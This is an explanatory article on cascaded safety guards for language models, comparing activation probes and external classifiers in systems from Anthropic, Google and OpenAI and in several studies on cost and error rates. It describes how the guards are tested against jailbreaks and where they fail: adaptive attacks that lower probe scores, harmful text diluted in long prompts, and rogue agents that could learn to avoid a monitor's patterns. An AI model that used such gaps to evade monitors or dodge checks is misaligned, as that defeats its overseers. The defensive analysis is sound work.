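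The cascade needed 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage classifier alone had cut computing threefold. Screening with a smaller classifier cut it by a further factor of about 1.8.

The first stage accounts for 77% of the total cost, so making it cheaper would save the most. Halving its cost would cut the total by about 38%, while halving the share of traffic sent to the second stage would cut it by about 12%. The developers therefore needed a first stage that cost almost nothing.

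### Reading the model's internal activity

For each token it processes, a language model computes thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The language model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes.

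Training the probe is harder than running it because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag them. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest raw probe scores. A token scoring +3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3, so the harmless opening has almost no influence. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

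On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work wasn't in the training data, the probe did almost as well as the larger external classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. These results are a good example of different kinds of guard making different mistakes, but the attacks were fixed and the researchers used the same test data to choose how to weight each pair.

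In the final version, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The two guards don't have to agree and neither has a veto, because a strong score from one can outweigh a weak opposing score from the other. Suppose the system blocks any total above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −1, the total is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange. If the scores are +1 and −2, the total is −0.35 and the exchange passes.

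### How strong the final result is

The final version used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic tested it for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious failure, after 30 hours. No attacker got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the added computing as about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic and the refusal rate as 87% below the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. The researchers' rebuilt version of the original system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and measured against that, the drop is about a third. The final version also refused slightly more often than the two before it.

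One failure is too few to show that the final version is more robust than the earlier cascade. Anthropic built the system, ran the contest and calculated the scores. It credits two government institutes and the research group FAR.AI with testing various versions, but the published failure rates come from its own programme. That programme missed weaknesses in the cascade without a probe. No attack in the bounty programme got highly detailed answers to all eight questions, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers don't report a similar result for the final version.

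Still, the reduction in computing is convincing. Even if the final version were no more robust than the first, it would offer the same protection with 3.5% of the computing.

### What a guard can see

The move from two classifiers to one suggests that the text a guard checks may matter more than the number of guards. In the refund chat, separate guards on the customer's question and the assistant's "Yes" could both work perfectly and still let the promise through, because neither checks the question and answer together.

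Anthropic's test doesn't isolate the effect of showing the classifier the prompt, because the exchange classifier also used a larger model to check replies than the old output classifier did. The larger model is partly why it cost 50% more. A cleaner test would give the same classifier the reply with and without the prompt.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), an independent study, shows what can happen when the second stage has less information. It used the typed judge Jev to protect a small Qwen model. The single gate blocked any prompt with a harmfulness score of at least 0.5. The tiered version blocked prompts at 0.9 or above and admitted those below 0.3. For the prompts in between, Jev checked the model's reply but was not given the prompt.

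| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Replies reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| Single gate | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
| Tiered, without the reply check | 6.5% | 1.6% | none |
| Tiered, with the reply check | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |

The tiered version refused far fewer harmless prompts than the single gate because it blocked only the highest-scoring prompts, which a single gate can also do. When the researchers raised the single gate's threshold until it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, it answered 4.6% of the harmful ones, fewer than the original tiered version did. The tiered version's reply check didn't contribute to the improvement. It stopped seven replies to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones.

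They then tuned all three thresholds of the tiered version for the same refusal rate, and it answered 3.9%. That was five fewer prompts out of 720, on the same data they used for tuning. On held-out prompts, the tuned versions did equally well, and the tiered one no longer reviewed any replies. A second stage may therefore add nothing beyond what a better threshold would provide.

The study used ordinary benchmark prompts, with no attackers trying to get past Jev, and counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as an answer. One of the researchers checked 40 such answers from the unguarded model and found that six were safe. A reply check that was also given the question might have done better.

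### Google's cascade

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a different arrangement for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe allows inputs with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a prompted language model. Here the order of the guards affects the verdicts, because the language model never checks inputs that the probe scores low or high, even when those scores are wrong.

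Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either guard alone when Flash was called on about 8% of inputs. The researchers also report outperforming Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which presumably means calling it on only about 2% of inputs. Calling Flash more often than the best setting made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right when Flash was wrong. But the margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings.

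The overall error rates, 2.0% for Flash and 2.6% for the selected probe, understate how often both guards miss attacks, because the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as missed attacks. They chose this weighting because attacks are rare.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
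| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

Long inputs were a particular problem. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none of them but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe averaged its scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, though its training data contained no long prompts.

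Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its output. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two kinds, but only 65% of attacks designed to lower the probe's score.

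Developers who can't see inside the main model can't use probes or GradientCuff. A probe also can't screen a text until the main model has started processing it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) instead uses a standalone guard that filters inputs before the main model receives them.

### What stacks with a judge cost

Published costs for stacks with a model judge are harder to find. *StepShield* (2026) describes a cascade that monitors agents with regular expressions and sends uncertain steps to a judge. The rules settled 74.2% of steps. If the rules cost nothing to run and each judged step costs $0.0003, monitoring a million steps would cost about $77, instead of $300 with the judge alone. Increasing the share of rogue agents from 1% to 20% barely changed the share of steps sent to the judge. But the saving includes steps that the rules wrongly cleared, so it would grow if an agent learned to avoid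 the patterns.

Xin and colleagues describe the cost differences between their filters as an ordinary trade-off with accuracy rather than prohibitive. These differences may matter more to a large service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's internal judge and related safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because OpenAI's judge covers many more subjects and the company often starts with stricter policies at launch.

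OpenAI also uses a cascade to limit the cost. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out anything on the subject, and the judge then decides whether it breaks the policy. The classifiers can flag content broadly because they only have to recognize the topic. In some cases OpenAI runs the judge without making the user wait, and intervenes if the judge finds a problem. Intervening afterwards may be acceptable for a chat reply, but it would be too late to stop a bank transfer.
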